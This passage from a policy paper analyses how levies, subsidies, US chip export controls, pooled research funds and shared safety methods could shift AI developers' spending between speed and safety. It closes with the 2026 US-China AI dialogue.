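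The paper distinguishes several ways in which countries can provide a public good, and subsidies and levies suit different ones. A breakthrough in making AI systems robust needs only one successful team, after which everyone can use it, so one country's subsidy could pay for it. Restraint is needed everywhere because unsafe development in any one place can endanger everyone, so a levy has to cover every country where such development could happen.

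Leading countries may still spend too little on safety if they fear that a rival will put the same resources into weapons or faster growth. The paper suggests that advanced countries outside the main rivalry could take the initiative, but notes that the countries with the most advanced AI are competing with one another. Britain's Alignment Project comes close to this role, though on a small scale.

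### Chip controls as a charge on foreign rivals

The United States can't tax Chinese developers' research, but it can make their computing power scarcer and more expensive by restricting exports of American chips. This is the existing policy closest to a levy on foreign competitors. A levy would raise revenue, but when the government refuses an export licence, it collects nothing, the American chipmaker loses a sale, and the Chinese developer may pay a middleman instead.

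The rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, renting that many would cost about $20 million a year. Anthropic's compute bill is roughly 900 times as large, so the limit would matter to any Chinese developer that tried to match that spending with rented American chips.

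The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later rents them to such a customer. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. A levy on computing power would need similar cooperation from countries that host data centres but have no leading developer of their own.

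There is little evidence of how much the controls have widened the American lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy, that China had ordered few of them, and that it was probably "many years behind" in building its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Bessent serves in the government that runs the controls, and he was talking about chips, not AI models.

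Few orders could mean that the controls are pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips, or that the companies can get better American ones elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports claims of black-market sales and the discovery of much newer Nvidia chips in a data centre that China Telecom used. So the controls make computing power harder to get, but some restricted chips still get through. Comparing American and Chinese models wouldn't show how much difference the controls make either, because nobody knows how good the Chinese models would be without them.

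The controls could also become less effective over time. If they help Chinese chipmakers find customers and improve, the United States will eventually have less to withhold.

### Would developers use a wider lead for safety or for speed?

The race model of Jensen and colleagues gives fairly hopeful results. The next table applies its equations to the earlier example of two identical developers, except that one is now abroad and pays a higher price for compute.

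| Foreign developer's compute price | Domestic performance compute | Domestic safety compute | Domestic developer's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | no change | no change | 50% | 19.0% |
| Doubled | −5% | +5% | 56% | 17.6% |
| Ten times as high | −26% | +6% | 70% | 13.3% |

The domestic developer mostly responds to its lead by putting less effort into performance, because more performance adds less to its chance of winning. The foreign developer also becomes less dangerous in this example, because its system is less capable. This depends on a strong trade-off between safety and performance, as it does with a levy on all compute. If the trade-off is weak, expensive chips could make the foreign developer more dangerous.

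The example has only one domestic developer, while the United States has several that compete with one another. A lead over China doesn't give any of them a lead over the others, so each still has a reason to hurry.

A domestic levy or limit could turn the national lead into extra time for safety. If chip controls put all American developers at least a year ahead of their foreign rivals, the government could impose the milder of Gan's common rules, which delays arrival by at most 12 months, without letting those rivals overtake them. Without the rule, the American developers would keep racing, and the lead would do little for safety. The modelled probability of catastrophe under the rule is 47 percent, which excludes any danger from the foreign developers.

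For now, the US government seems to be using chip controls more to stay ahead than to buy time. Bessent described the US lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and President Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

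### Matching levies, pooled funds and shared methods

Matching levies would remove most of the advantage of moving abroad. Each government could charge its own developers and keep the revenue, so no money would need to cross borders. But a government could collect the levy and then refund it through relief on another tax, as Alberta plans to do with its levy on data-centre hardware. An agreement would therefore have to cover tax relief and subsidies as well as the rate of the levy.

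Governments would also need to know how much computing power each country has. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Sharing such records would make a levy easier to check, but a government might not want a military rival to see its records.

**A pooled research fund** requires much less trust. In the example above, two countries that share the cost of the 75 percent subsidy each gain 9. If one stops paying, the other loses some money but doesn't fall behind in a race, and it can go back to the smaller subsidy it would choose on its own. The countries would still have to agree on what to fund, and each might try to steer the money to its own developers.

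**Sharing safety methods** requires the least agreement, because a country can simply publish them. Blomquist and colleagues list work that countries can share with little risk, including tests of safety properties, tools for detecting harmful output, shutdown mechanisms and procedures for responding to incidents. Alignment and reliability research is harder to separate from capability research, so they suggest sharing it through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of it. A rival would then learn the principle of a method without every technical detail.

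### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a modest form of sharing safety methods.

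Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

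A joint levy seems a long way off. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump rejects global regulation of AI, while Xi has called for open-source AI and more international cooperation. Xi's position could fit a pooled fund or published safety methods, but openly released models can also spread dangerous capabilities.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri that Caixin published on 24 November, proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A common release standard could work like a matching penalty, with each government enforcing it on its own developers. It would not cover unreleased models, and each government would need a way to check the other's tests.
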